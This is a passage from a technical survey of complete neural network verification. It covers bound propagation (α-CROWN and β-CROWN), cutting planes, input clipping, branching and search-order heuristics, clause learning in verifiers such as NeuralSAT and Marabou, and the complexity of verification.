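The slope α matters when the verifier needs an upper limit on f, for example because f feeds a further ReLU. Bounding f from above means bounding −f from below, and there P and Q have positive coefficients. With P ≥ ap and Q ≥ bq,

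f ≤ x1 + 1.5 − a(x1 + x2) − b(x1 − x2),

which is at most 1.5 + |1 − a − b| + |a − b| in the box. If both slopes are 0, or both are 1, the limit is 2.5. If both are 1/2, it is 1.5, the true maximum.

*Fast and Complete* introduced the method now known as α-CROWN, which finds good slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting the slopes at any time.

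α-CROWN can even beat a linear program over the triangles. The linear program needs fixed limits for every neuron, and verifiers usually took these from a cheap method. α-CROWN computes the limits with adjustable slopes as well, so changing a slope in an early layer can shrink the triangles in later layers. This doesn't break the barrier that Salman and colleagues proved, because their linear program uses limits that are themselves the result of linear programs.

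### A multiplier for each split

When a verifier fixes a neuron as active, CROWN sets z = t but drops the condition t ≥ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restores the condition by adding a term to the bound. The term is −βt for a neuron fixed as active and βt for one fixed as inactive, where the multiplier β is at least zero. The term is never positive for inputs that satisfy the split, so adding it cannot make the bound too high.

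For example, the minimum of x on [−1, 1] after the split x ≥ 0 is 0, but without the multiplier the verifier's lower bound is −1. The multiplier changes the objective to (1 − β)x, which gives a lower bound of −|1 − β|. This equals the exact minimum at β = 1. At β = 2 the bound is −1 again, which is valid but no better than the bound without the multiplier. β-CROWN uses gradients to adjust both the multipliers and the slopes.

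The multipliers also reveal contradictory splits. In the three-neuron network at r = 4, no input makes the first neuron inactive and the other two active. The margin's formula for this pattern is −2x1 − 1.5, and CROWN returns its minimum over the whole box, −9.5. With no neuron left to split, the verifier cannot get rid of this empty subproblem. *Fast and Complete* resorted to a linear programming solver in such cases. β-CROWN can use a multiplier of 4 for the first neuron and 2 for each of the others, which adds

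4(x1 + 3) − 2(x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) = 12.

The bound rises to 2.5, and the verifier discards the pattern. Larger multipliers would raise it without limit.

Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with the best slopes and multipliers gives the same bound as the linear program with the same neuron limits. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron, this bound is exact, so branch-and-bound remains complete. In practice, the gradient steps may stop short of the best values, which can weaken a bound but never makes it unsound.

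Bound propagation suits GPUs because its backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The subproblems share the network's weights, so a GPU can bound many of them together. *Fast and Complete* bounded them in batches of 200 to 400. Linear programming solvers are hard to parallelize this way.

### What the speed achieved in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. They ran it with two rules for choosing which neurons to split, BaBSR's and the newer FSB. The table gives averages per property, including timeouts.

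| Verifier | Time: Base | Time: Wide | Time: Deep | Subproblems: Base | Subproblems: Wide | Subproblems: Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 s | 2,871 s | 2,751 s | 1,021 | 813 | 401 |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 496 s | 106 s | 119,523 | 80,520 | 2,455 |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR rule | 226 s | 118 s | 6.1 s | 509,609 | 217,691 | 205 |
| β-CROWN, FSB rule | 118 s | 78 s | 5.7 s | 208,018 | 116,913 | 41 |

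The figures for the first two verifiers come from their own papers, so different hardware explains part of the gap. Most of the gain on the Base network came from processing subproblems faster. The verifier based on linear programs took over two seconds per subproblem, while β-CROWN processed more than 2,000 per second. On the Deep network, β-CROWN also needed far fewer subproblems than *Fast and Complete*, which lacks the multipliers.

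β-CROWN also beat verifiers with tighter relaxations. The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each method proved robust. PRIMA relaxes several neurons jointly, and the last column gives the share that withstood an attack, which no sound verifier can exceed.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
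| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 25.9 | 62.4 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

On the first two networks, a mixed-integer solver used 80% of the time budget to tighten some neuron limits before β-CROWN's search. On another MNIST network, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that requires more computation, proved 43.4% of 200 images robust and took over 20 hours per image. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust, taking 21 seconds per image.

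### Cutting planes

Fast bounds can be combined with joint relaxations. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every input in the box but excludes some of the false values that the triangles allow. The joint inequality P + Q ≤ (p + q)/2 + r for the three-neuron network is one example. A multiplier can add this inequality to the bound, as it does for a split, and a multiplier of 1 gives the exact minimum without solving a linear program.

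α,β-CROWN has two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN (2022) can use cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS (2024) infers them from the branch-and-bound search itself. On the same MNIST network with 200 images, Zhou and colleagues measured 71.0% proved robust with β-CROWN alone, 71.5% with GCP-CROWN and 76.0% with BICCOS. At most 76.5% are robust.

### Shrinking the input box

Splits and cutting planes tighten the final bound but leave most neuron limits unchanged. Recomputing them all for every subproblem would take too long, so implementations of β-CROWN compute them once at the start. Clip-and-Verify, published by Zhou and colleagues in December 2025, updates the limits with little computation by using linear inequalities to cut away parts of the input box.

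The search produces the inequalities as by-products. After an input split, the final bound is a linear function of the input, and the verifier needs to keep only the part of the box where that function is not positive. After a neuron split, the condition on the neuron's pre-activation gives a linear inequality on the input.

**Relaxed clipping** keeps the remaining set a box. For each input coordinate, it sets all the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for the most extreme value this coordinate can still take. Take the three-neuron network at r = 1 and the half of the box where x1 is between 0 and 1. The triangle bound there is

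f ≥ 1/6 − x1/3,

which is positive for x1 below 1/2. Only the part with x1 from 1/2 to 1 remains. On this smaller box, the second and third neurons have limits −0.5 and 2, and the new bound is f ≥ 0.7 − 0.6·x1, which is at least 0.1. The other half works the same way. Without clipping, the verifier needed two further rounds of input splits.

The saving comes from reusing each neuron's linear bounds, which remain valid on the smaller box. In one network with three hidden layers, re-evaluating them took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new pass.

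**Complete clipping** minimises a neuron's linear bound over exactly those points of the box that satisfy the inequality, rather than over a smaller box enclosing them. With one inequality, the result is a concave, piecewise linear function of a single multiplier. Its slope changes only where an input's coefficient becomes zero, so the verifier can find the best multiplier by sorting those points. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy even when limited to ten iterations. For large networks, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores.

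Zhou and colleagues tested both methods with input splits on three competition benchmarks: lsnc (neural controllers), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). In these tests, relaxed clipping included a variant that splits a box and then clips each half.

| Benchmark | Quantity | α,β-CROWN | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | subproblems | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
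| lsnc | total time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | subproblems | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| ACAS Xu | total time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | subproblems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| nn4sys | total time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Fewer subproblems do not always mean less time. Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems on lsnc but saved only 27% of the time, and on nn4sys it was slower than no clipping. The times in the first column may come from the 2024 competition rather than the machine used for the others, so the subproblem counts are the safer comparison. The number of verified properties rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

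The gains in verified properties are larger with neuron splits on image classifiers. The table gives the percentage of properties proved.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

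### Which neuron to split

Filtered smart branching (FSB, 2021) tries a split on each neuron that BaBSR shortlists. It bounds both halves with fast bound propagation and chooses the neuron whose split improves the bound most. This filtered form of strong branching is practical because the bounds are quick to compute.

FSB still looks only one split ahead. In the three-neuron network at r = 1, it would measure no gain from splitting either unstable neuron, although splitting both proves robustness. Lookahead branching, which Davis and colleagues published in 2026, simulates a second split inside each half before scoring a neuron. Its scores favour splits that make similar progress in both halves. In Marabou, the score is ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of further neurons settled in the two halves. Settling 5 in each half scores 2.3, while settling 9 in one and 1 in the other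 scores 0.8. In α,β-CROWN, the score depends on the neurons' bounds instead. Because simulation takes time, both verifiers use lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most subproblems, and use their usual rule further down.

A verifier can also learn which neurons to split. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) use reinforcement learning to train an agent inside Marabou. At each node, the agent receives as input every neuron's limits and its scores under existing rules, the depth of the tree, and the number of unfixed neurons. It chooses a neuron to split and which half to explore first. When the search below that node ends, the agent receives a penalty equal to the number of splits in that subtree divided by the number in a full tree. The agent first imitates existing rules, then learns from its own searches.

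### Which subproblem to take next

The verifier also chooses the order in which it works through open subproblems. The order matters little if the network is robust, because the verifier has to settle all of them. If the network is not robust, a good order can lead to a counterexample early.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, score each open subproblem by

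½ · (depth in the tree / number of ReLUs) + ½ · (its bound / the lowest bound).

A very negative bound suggests a counterexample. So does a bound that is still negative deep in the tree, where many splits have already removed much of the relaxation error. The verifier ABONN uses both signs to score the two halves of each split. It starts at the root and, at each node, moves to the half with the higher total of this score and a bonus for halves it has seldom visited. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in game-playing programs.

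*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes Oliva, a verifier that uses the same kind of score. One version always follows the more suspicious half. The other sometimes picks a half at random, but less often as the search goes on.

Verdict-boundary mining saves work on proofs as well. Along a path down the tree, the bound usually rises as the verifier fixes more neurons, and the path ends where the bound turns positive. Ordinary branch-and-bound computes a bound after every split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix several neurons at once and skip the bounds in between. For example, if the bound is −4 at the root and −3 after five splits, a straight line reaches zero after 20 splits, so the verifier tries that depth next. It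 adjusts the depth until it finds the split where the bound turns positive, then queues the other half of every split leading to that point.

The method relies on the bound rising steadily, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee. On four of five networks, the bound never fell on over 97% of paths. On the fifth, an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, it never fell on 72.3% of paths. A fall in the bound can temporarily misdirect the search but cannot make a proof wrong.

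### How the gains compare

| Rule | Test set | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | 300 properties of three CIFAR-10 networks | BaBSR, both in β-CROWN | 7% to 48% less time |
| Lookahead, in α,β-CROWN | six image benchmarks, only robust cases that needed splits | FSB | 15% to 24% less time, 413 solved instead of 411 |
| Lookahead, in Marabou | 2,355 problems in six groups | BaBSR | 1,228 solved instead of 1,192 |
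| Learned splitting | 170 safety and 2,970 robustness queries on ACAS Xu | best fixed rule in Marabou | 10% and 6% less time |
| ABONN | 552 problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | breadth-first search | 397 solved instead of 230 |
| Oliva, greedy version | 690 problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | breadth-first search | 539 solved instead of 276 |
| Verdict-boundary mining | 500 problems on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | 17% to 29% less time |

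These gains cannot be compared with one another because the test sets, computers and baselines differ. The first two rows are the clearest evidence because only the splitting rule differs in each comparison, within a fast verifier. In Marabou, almost half of the additional problems lookahead solved came from one benchmark, where it solved 47 instead of 30. With other settings, it solved as few as 36 there.

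Reported time savings can depend heavily on the baseline. Swisa and Katz report savings of up to 56.20%, but that figure compares the agent with the weakest of three fixed rules. Against the best rule on the same queries, the saving is 5.88%. That is about 17 hours over the 2,970 robustness queries, which still exceeds the roughly two hours spent on training.

The large gains of ABONN and Oliva come mainly from problems with counterexamples. On problems that ended in a proof, Oliva was about as fast as breadth-first search. Both papers also report solving many more problems than α,β-CROWN, but their experiments ran it on an eight-core processor, although it gets its speed from GPUs. The advantage over α,β-CROWN also depends on the problems. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Oliva solved 539 of 690 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 307. When Ren and colleagues compared the two on 500 problems with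 the same five network architectures, α,β-CROWN solved 371 and Oliva 328. α,β-CROWN completed more proofs in that comparison, although Oliva found more counterexamples.

Verdict-boundary mining can at most halve the number of bounds computed for a given tree by skipping inner nodes, because a binary tree has almost as many inner nodes as leaves and a proof still needs a bound at every leaf. The largest saving that Ren and colleagues report is 44.7%, and in the worst case their method took 16.7% longer than α,β-CROWN.

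The 2026 competition does not isolate the effect of these rules either. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winning version of α,β-CROWN still combined α-CROWN, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. ACT, a new tool that draws on ABONN, Oliva and verdict-boundary mining, came tenth. However, it entered only some of the benchmarks, and it differs from α,β-CROWN in much more than its search order.

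## From 2023: learning from refuted patterns and finding stable neurons during the search

Most branch-and-bound verifiers treat subproblems as independent, so they may rediscover the same contradiction in many branches. SAT solvers avoid this by recording the cause of each failure as a new clause. Planet did something similar in 2017, and since 2023 several verifiers have combined the technique with faster bound computation.

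### How NeuralSAT searches

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe NeuralSAT, which gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. It repeats these steps:

1. **Propagate.** If a clause leaves only one possible state for a neuron, fix the neuron in that state. Repeat until no clause does.
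2. **Bound.** Use a linear program to check whether any input fits the neurons fixed so far. If so, compute bounds on the neurons and the margin, and fix every neuron that the bounds now show to be stable.
3. **Decide.** If the margin could still be negative, choose another neuron with FSB and fix it.
4. **Learn.** If step 1 or 2 rules out a counterexample, add a clause that forbids the responsible combination, undo the decisions that led to it, and return to step 1.

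The network is robust if a failure occurs when there is no decision left to undo.

Their example has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. Written as a margin, the network's output is

f = 1 + ReLU(g) − ReLU(h), where g = 1 − x1/2 + x2/2 and h = x1 + x2 − 1.

The first lower bound on f is −1, so NeuralSAT has to make a decision, and it fixes neuron h as inactive. This raises the bound to 1, which rules out a counterexample there, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "h is active" and undoes the decision. Propagation now fixes h as active, so x1 + x2 is at least 1. Because x1 is at most 1, x2 cannot be negative, and g is at least 0.5. NeuralSAT therefore fixes neuron g as active too, without a split. With both neurons active, f = 3 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.5. No decisions remain, so the proof is complete.

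Learned clauses can also contradict one another before the verifier computes any bound. In another example from the same paper, the third decision makes neuron 5 inactive and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. NeuralSAT already has four clauses:

- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

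Tracing the contradiction back shows that neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 5 is inactive. NeuralSAT adds this as a new clause. Because the fourth and fifth decisions did not contribute to the contradiction, it returns directly to the third decision and fixes neuron 1 as inactive.

### When a clause saves work

The three-neuron network at r = 4 has one impossible pattern, with the first neuron inactive and the other two active. If this network is part of a larger one and the verifier splits on ten unrelated neurons before it reaches these three, ordinary branch-and-bound may have to refute the same combination in as many as 1,024 branches. A verifier that learns a clause naming only the three neurons refutes it once. In the other branches, once two of the neurons match the forbidden combination, propagation sets the third to the opposite of its state in that combination.

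A clause that names all 13 decisions would not save any work, because every other branch differs from the refuted one in at least one decision and so already satisfies the clause. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own method, BICCOS, in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*.

A long clause can still help in a different search tree, where a branch may make the same decisions in another order. NeuralSAT therefore restarts after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, up to three times. It keeps its clauses but splits neurons in a new order. On 60 hard CIFAR-10 problems with a 30-minute limit, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without, while α,β-CROWN solved all 60. The comparison between the two versions of NeuralSAT does not isolate the effect of clauses, because both learn them and a new splitting order may help by itself.

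A clause saves work only if it also applies to branches that are still open. Duong and colleagues also report that clauses contained 16 neurons on average in a network with 62,464, so each clause could block 2^62,448 patterns. This figure overstates the benefit, because refuting a branch with 16 decisions removes just as many patterns without a clause.

Some problems have no short clauses to learn. In the earlier example with ten copies of the three-neuron network, the verifier can refute a branch only after fixing all 20 unstable neurons. Each clause therefore involves all 20 and excludes only one pattern, so clause learning would not shrink the tree.

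### Finding the decisions responsible

To shorten a refuted combination, BICCOS ranks its decisions by how much each one raised the bound, drops some of those with the least effect, and recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter combination is impossible too, and BICCOS tries to shorten it further. Before the main search, it also grows several small trees that split on different neurons, since a combination refuted in one tree can remove branches in another.

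BICCOS turns each combination into a cutting plane. If a1, a2 and a3 are the 0/1 variables of the three neurons above, the inequality is

a2 + a3 − a1 ≤ 1.

It also restricts fractional values, so it can tighten the bound before the verifier splits on any of these neurons. On image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver did not improve on β-CROWN, while BICCOS solved 11 more problems.

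Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, avoid the repeated bound computations by reading the responsible decisions off the proof that a subproblem has no solution. For the impossible pattern at r = 4, such a proof is the equation

(x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) − 2(x1 + 3) = −6.

The pattern requires each of the three terms on the left to be at least zero, so their sum cannot be −6. Unrelated decisions do not appear in the equation, so the clause omits them. If a proof relies on a limit that the verifier derived earlier, PICID traces that limit back to the decisions that led to it.

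PICID combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. Compared with Marabou's proof-producing version, it raised the number of proofs from 87 to 95 on ACAS Xu, from 165 to 209 on MNIST, and from 209 to 246 on SafeNLP, a set of small text classifiers. But on MNIST it found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 35. PICID also changed the splitting rule, so the learned clauses may not explain the whole difference. NeuralSAT completed 135 proofs on the same ACAS Xu problems. Isac and colleagues attribute its higher count to incomplete bounding methods that PICID lacks. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes another solver that extracts contradictory sets of decisions and learns clauses from them.

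### Neurons that become stable during the search

In the two-neuron example, neuron g is unstable on the whole box but becomes stable once h is active. A verifier can use this kind of stability without retraining or changing the network.

NeuralSAT finds such neurons only if its fast bounds reveal them. VeriStable, the extension of NeuralSAT presented in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, also uses an optimisation solver to tighten the bounds on selected neurons. The paper illustrates it on a network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons.

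| Neuron | Fast bounds | After the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | −2.1 to 0.5 | no change |
| Layer 1, second | −0.6 to 1.2 | no change |
| Layer 2, first | −0.42 to 0.16 | −0.3 to 0.09 |
| Layer 2, second | −0.16 to 0.9 | 0.0 to 0.9 |

The last neuron turns out to be active for all inputs, which halves the number of conceivable patterns from 16 to 8. The tighter limits also raise the lower bound on the margin from −0.1663 to −0.0942. VeriStable then splits the second neuron in the first layer. The bound for the inactive half is 0.0001, just enough to rule out a counterexample, so VeriStable learns that the neuron must be active. The bound for the active half is −0.0941, so it needs more splits.

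In this example, the linear program found a stable neuron before the first split. Later calls work on the inputs that remain after some splits, but this network is too small for them to find any more stable neurons.

### What the extra programs cost

To avoid being as slow as reluBaB, VeriStable calls the solver only at some points in the search and tries at most 64 neurons each time. It starts with neurons that have a limit close to zero, since these need the least tightening to become stable. For each neuron, it first tightens the limit nearer zero, then tightens the other only if the neuron is still unstable. Each call therefore involves at most 128 optimisation problems. These use the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, but without 0/1 variables for neurons that are already fixed.

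Calls near the top of the tree save the most work. A neuron found stable before the first split halves the number of conceivable patterns in the whole tree, while one found after ten splits halves it in only one of up to 1,024 subtrees. In tests, VeriStable found most of its stable neurons early. The average number found per call was low but varied widely, and the calls took up a considerable share of the running time.

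The main test used MNIST networks with 700 to 5,100 neurons. The researchers generated 608 problems and discarded those that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, a verifier that uses joint relaxations, solved within 200 seconds. Of the 90 that remained, they kept the 51 that at least one verifier solved. VeriStable also adds restarts and a parallel search that processes up to 4,000 subproblems at once. The table shows the effect of each addition, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem.

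| Version | Solved, of 51 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| + stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| + parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| + parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| + parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| + all three | 48 | 330 s |

The increase from 4 solved problems to 48 comes from combining stabilisation, parallel search and restarts. Stabilisation alone solved only two more problems than NeuralSAT, but adding it to parallel search and restarts raised the number solved from 17 to 48. One likely reason is that stable neurons make the search tree narrower, so each parallel step covers more of it.

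α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 problems, but the selection worked against it by removing every problem it could solve quickly. The gain over NeuralSAT also depends on the difficulty of the problems. On four standard benchmarks, NeuralSAT completed 367 proofs, while VeriStable and α,β-CROWN completed 392 each.

### Reusing clauses for other radii

To find the largest radius at which a network is robust, a verifier usually has to check many radii around the same input. In March 2026, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, showed how it can carry clauses from one query to the next. A clause remains valid if three conditions hold:

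- The network is the same.
- The new set of inputs lies inside the old one.
- Every output that counts as a violation in the new query also did in the old one.

A verifier can therefore reuse clauses from a larger radius at a smaller one, but not the other way around. In the three-neuron network at r = 1, the pattern with all neurons active contains no counterexample, so a verifier may learn a clause that forbids that pattern. At r = 1.6, the same pattern contains the counterexample (1.6, 0), so reusing the clause could lead to a false proof. The impossible pattern found at r = 4 remains impossible at every smaller radius.

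A search for the largest robust radius usually bisects an interval, so the radius being tested goes up and down. At each radius, the method loads only the clauses learned at larger radii. A query that ended in a counterexample or ran out of time can still supply clauses from the branches it refuted. Even clauses that name every decision on a branch can be useful, because each query builds a new search tree.

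Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tested it on 1,000 MNIST images, using a network with two layers of 256 neurons. With it, Marabou determined the radius to within 0.001 for 185 images instead of 160, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. On average, Marabou recorded 107 clauses per task, and inherited clauses closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron only 8.2 times.

Input splitting also meets the conditions, since each half of a box lies inside the whole. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds. This excludes 189 queries that Marabou solved without splitting, where reuse could not have helped. A third test looked for small sets of pixels that determine a traffic sign's label. Reuse made the final sets only slightly smaller (844 pixels instead of 849), but the verifier tended to reach small sets sooner.

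### Lookahead lemmas

The clauses described so far come from branches that the verifier has already refuted, but a verifier can also look for clauses before the search begins. Davis and colleagues had noticed that the simulated splits in lookahead branching sometimes yield such clauses as a by-product. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) made finding them the main purpose.

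Their method fixes each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, and computes quick bounds each time. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the neuron must be in the opposite state. If they force another neuron into one state, the method records an implication. In the two-neuron example, fixing h as inactive rules out a counterexample, so h must be active. Fixing h as active forces g to be active, so if g is inactive, h must be inactive too.

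Because the method fixes one neuron at a time, these first tests cannot find every useful combination. In the three-neuron network at r = 4, making the first neuron inactive still allows either of the other two to be active. The contradiction appears only when all three are fixed.

The verifier uses the implications throughout the search:

- At each subproblem, a SAT solver checks whether the fixed neurons contradict the implications, and fixes any neurons that follow from them.
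- When the verifier learns a longer clause, it removes neurons whose states follow from the others. It can also rebuild the forbidden combination one neuron at a time and stop as soon as the bounds refute it.
- When the search has settled more neurons for the whole problem, the method repeats the tests on those that are still unstable.

Davis and Wu added the method to versions of Marabou and α,β-CROWN that already used PICID and BICCOS, respectively.

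| Verifier | Benchmark | Proofs, without and with lemmas | Counterexamples, without and with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 and 124 | 24 and 24 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 and 137 | 27 and 29 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 and 266 | 596 and 575 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 91 and 92 | 100 and 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 88 and 90 | 94 and 94 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 95 and 97 | 70 and 70 |
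| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 and 135 | 43 and 43 |

Marabou completed 10% to 34% more proofs, and α,β-CROWN 1% to 3% more. α,β-CROWN had less room to improve because it had only 9 to 35 timeouts per benchmark, compared with 40 to 238 for Marabou. Davis and Wu attribute the lost counterexamples on SafeNLP to chance, because the lemmas change the order in which Marabou explores subproblems.

The tests took 19.2% of Marabou's running time on MNIST and at most 6% on every other benchmark. On CNN-B-Adv, the lemmas cut the average number of subproblems from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time per proof fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

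## 2018 to 2026: what depth, width and input dimension each cost

Learned clauses and lemmas shorten many searches, but unless P = NP no technique can shorten all of them. The proof of NP-completeness allows any number of inputs and neurons, so it doesn't show which feature of a network makes verification hard. Since 2018, theorists have shown which restrictions make verification easy by fixing some of these quantities and letting the others grow.

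### Approximation with a guarantee

A verifier could approximate the distance R from the input to the nearest adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may certify only a smaller radius r, and the ratio R/r measures how far r falls short of R. A guarantee that this ratio never exceeds 2, for example, would be useful even if finding R exactly is hard.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation of the smallest input change that alters a network's classification to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Here n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. With 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. The proof uses the known hardness of approximating Set Cover, the problem of covering a set of elements with as few of the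 given subsets as possible. The theorem defines distance as the sum of the absolute changes to all input coordinates, so it does not directly apply to the maximum norm.

Fast bounds can be much tighter on particular networks. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact values that Reluplex found on small networks, and their methods ran more than 10,000 times faster.

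### One hidden layer and few inputs

Even a network with a single hidden layer can be hard to verify, as Sälzer and Lange's construction shows, but their construction needs one input for every variable of the formula. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, considered the case where the input dimension d stays fixed and only the number of neurons n grows.

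With one hidden layer, there are at most about n^d/d! regions, and the verifier solves a linear program on each. For a single margin, the running time is at most of the order

d² · n^(d+2)/d!

times the cost of one linear program. This is polynomial in n for any fixed d, but the degree rises with d. With five inputs, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the expression by 2^7 = 128. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it multiplies it by 2^786.

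Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks. These networks compute several linear functions of the input, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of the minima. In any region where the ordering of the linear functions by value stays the same, the output equals one of them. The verifier can therefore cut the input space along the hyperplanes where two of the functions are equal, and again solve linear programs on the regions.

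Every ReLU network has an equivalent lattice network, but the lattice network can be enormous, so converting to one doesn't always make verification easy, even when there are few inputs. For example, the tent map with 40 neurons has 1,048,576 linear pieces between 0 and 1. Its lattice version needs a separate linear function for each piece, and a version with one hidden layer needs over a million neurons.

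### Enumerating the regions of a deep network

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse the same approach for deeper networks. Their algorithm cuts the input space into regions layer by layer, so its running time grows like the upper bound on the number of regions. With L hidden layers of width n, it is

n^(L·d)

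times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the network. (The paper has (ℓ − 1)d in the exponent because it counts the output layer as one of ℓ layers.)

This formula raises width to the power of depth times input dimension. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51. The table shows how much each change to the network would raise this number.

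| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| Doubling the width to 100 | 2^30, about 1.1 billion |
| Adding a seventh hidden layer | 50^5, about 310 million |
| Adding a sixth input | 50^6, about 16 billion |

These are upper limits for one algorithm. Froese and colleagues rely on two standard assumptions about hard problems to find out whether a better algorithm could avoid such growth.

### Two assumptions about hard problems

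The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with v variables in time 2^o(v), where o(v) is any quantity that grows more slowly than v. An algorithm that solved them all in 2^√v steps would refute it. ETH implies P ≠ NP but is stronger, since P ≠ NP alone would allow running times between polynomial and exponential.

The second assumption concerns problems with a parameter, such as the input dimension d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where f can be any function but the exponent c does not depend on d. This can be much smaller than N^d. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2^d · N² is about a billion, while N^d is 10^30.

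The W-hierarchy is a series of problem classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. The classes are defined through the task of deciding whether a logic circuit can output "true" with exactly k of its inputs set to true, where k is the parameter. A class's level is the largest number of gates with more than two inputs allowed on any path through the circuit. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and the ETH implies this too.

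### Finding a clique with a network

Froese and colleagues study positivity, the question of whether any input makes a network's output positive. If the output is a negated margin, this means looking for a counterexample anywhere in the input space.

Their proof for one hidden layer starts from a problem about graphs, which consist of vertices joined by edges. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the task is to find a clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, with exactly one vertex of each colour. Under the ETH, no algorithm can solve this problem in time ρ(k) · V^(o(k)), where V is the number of vertices and ρ is any computable function.

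The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The hidden layer then produces two kinds of spikes, each of height 1 and built from three ReLUs:

- For each vertex, there is a spike where its colour's input is within 1/8 of the vertex's number.
- For each edge, there is a spike where the sum of the two colours' inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two vertices' numbers.

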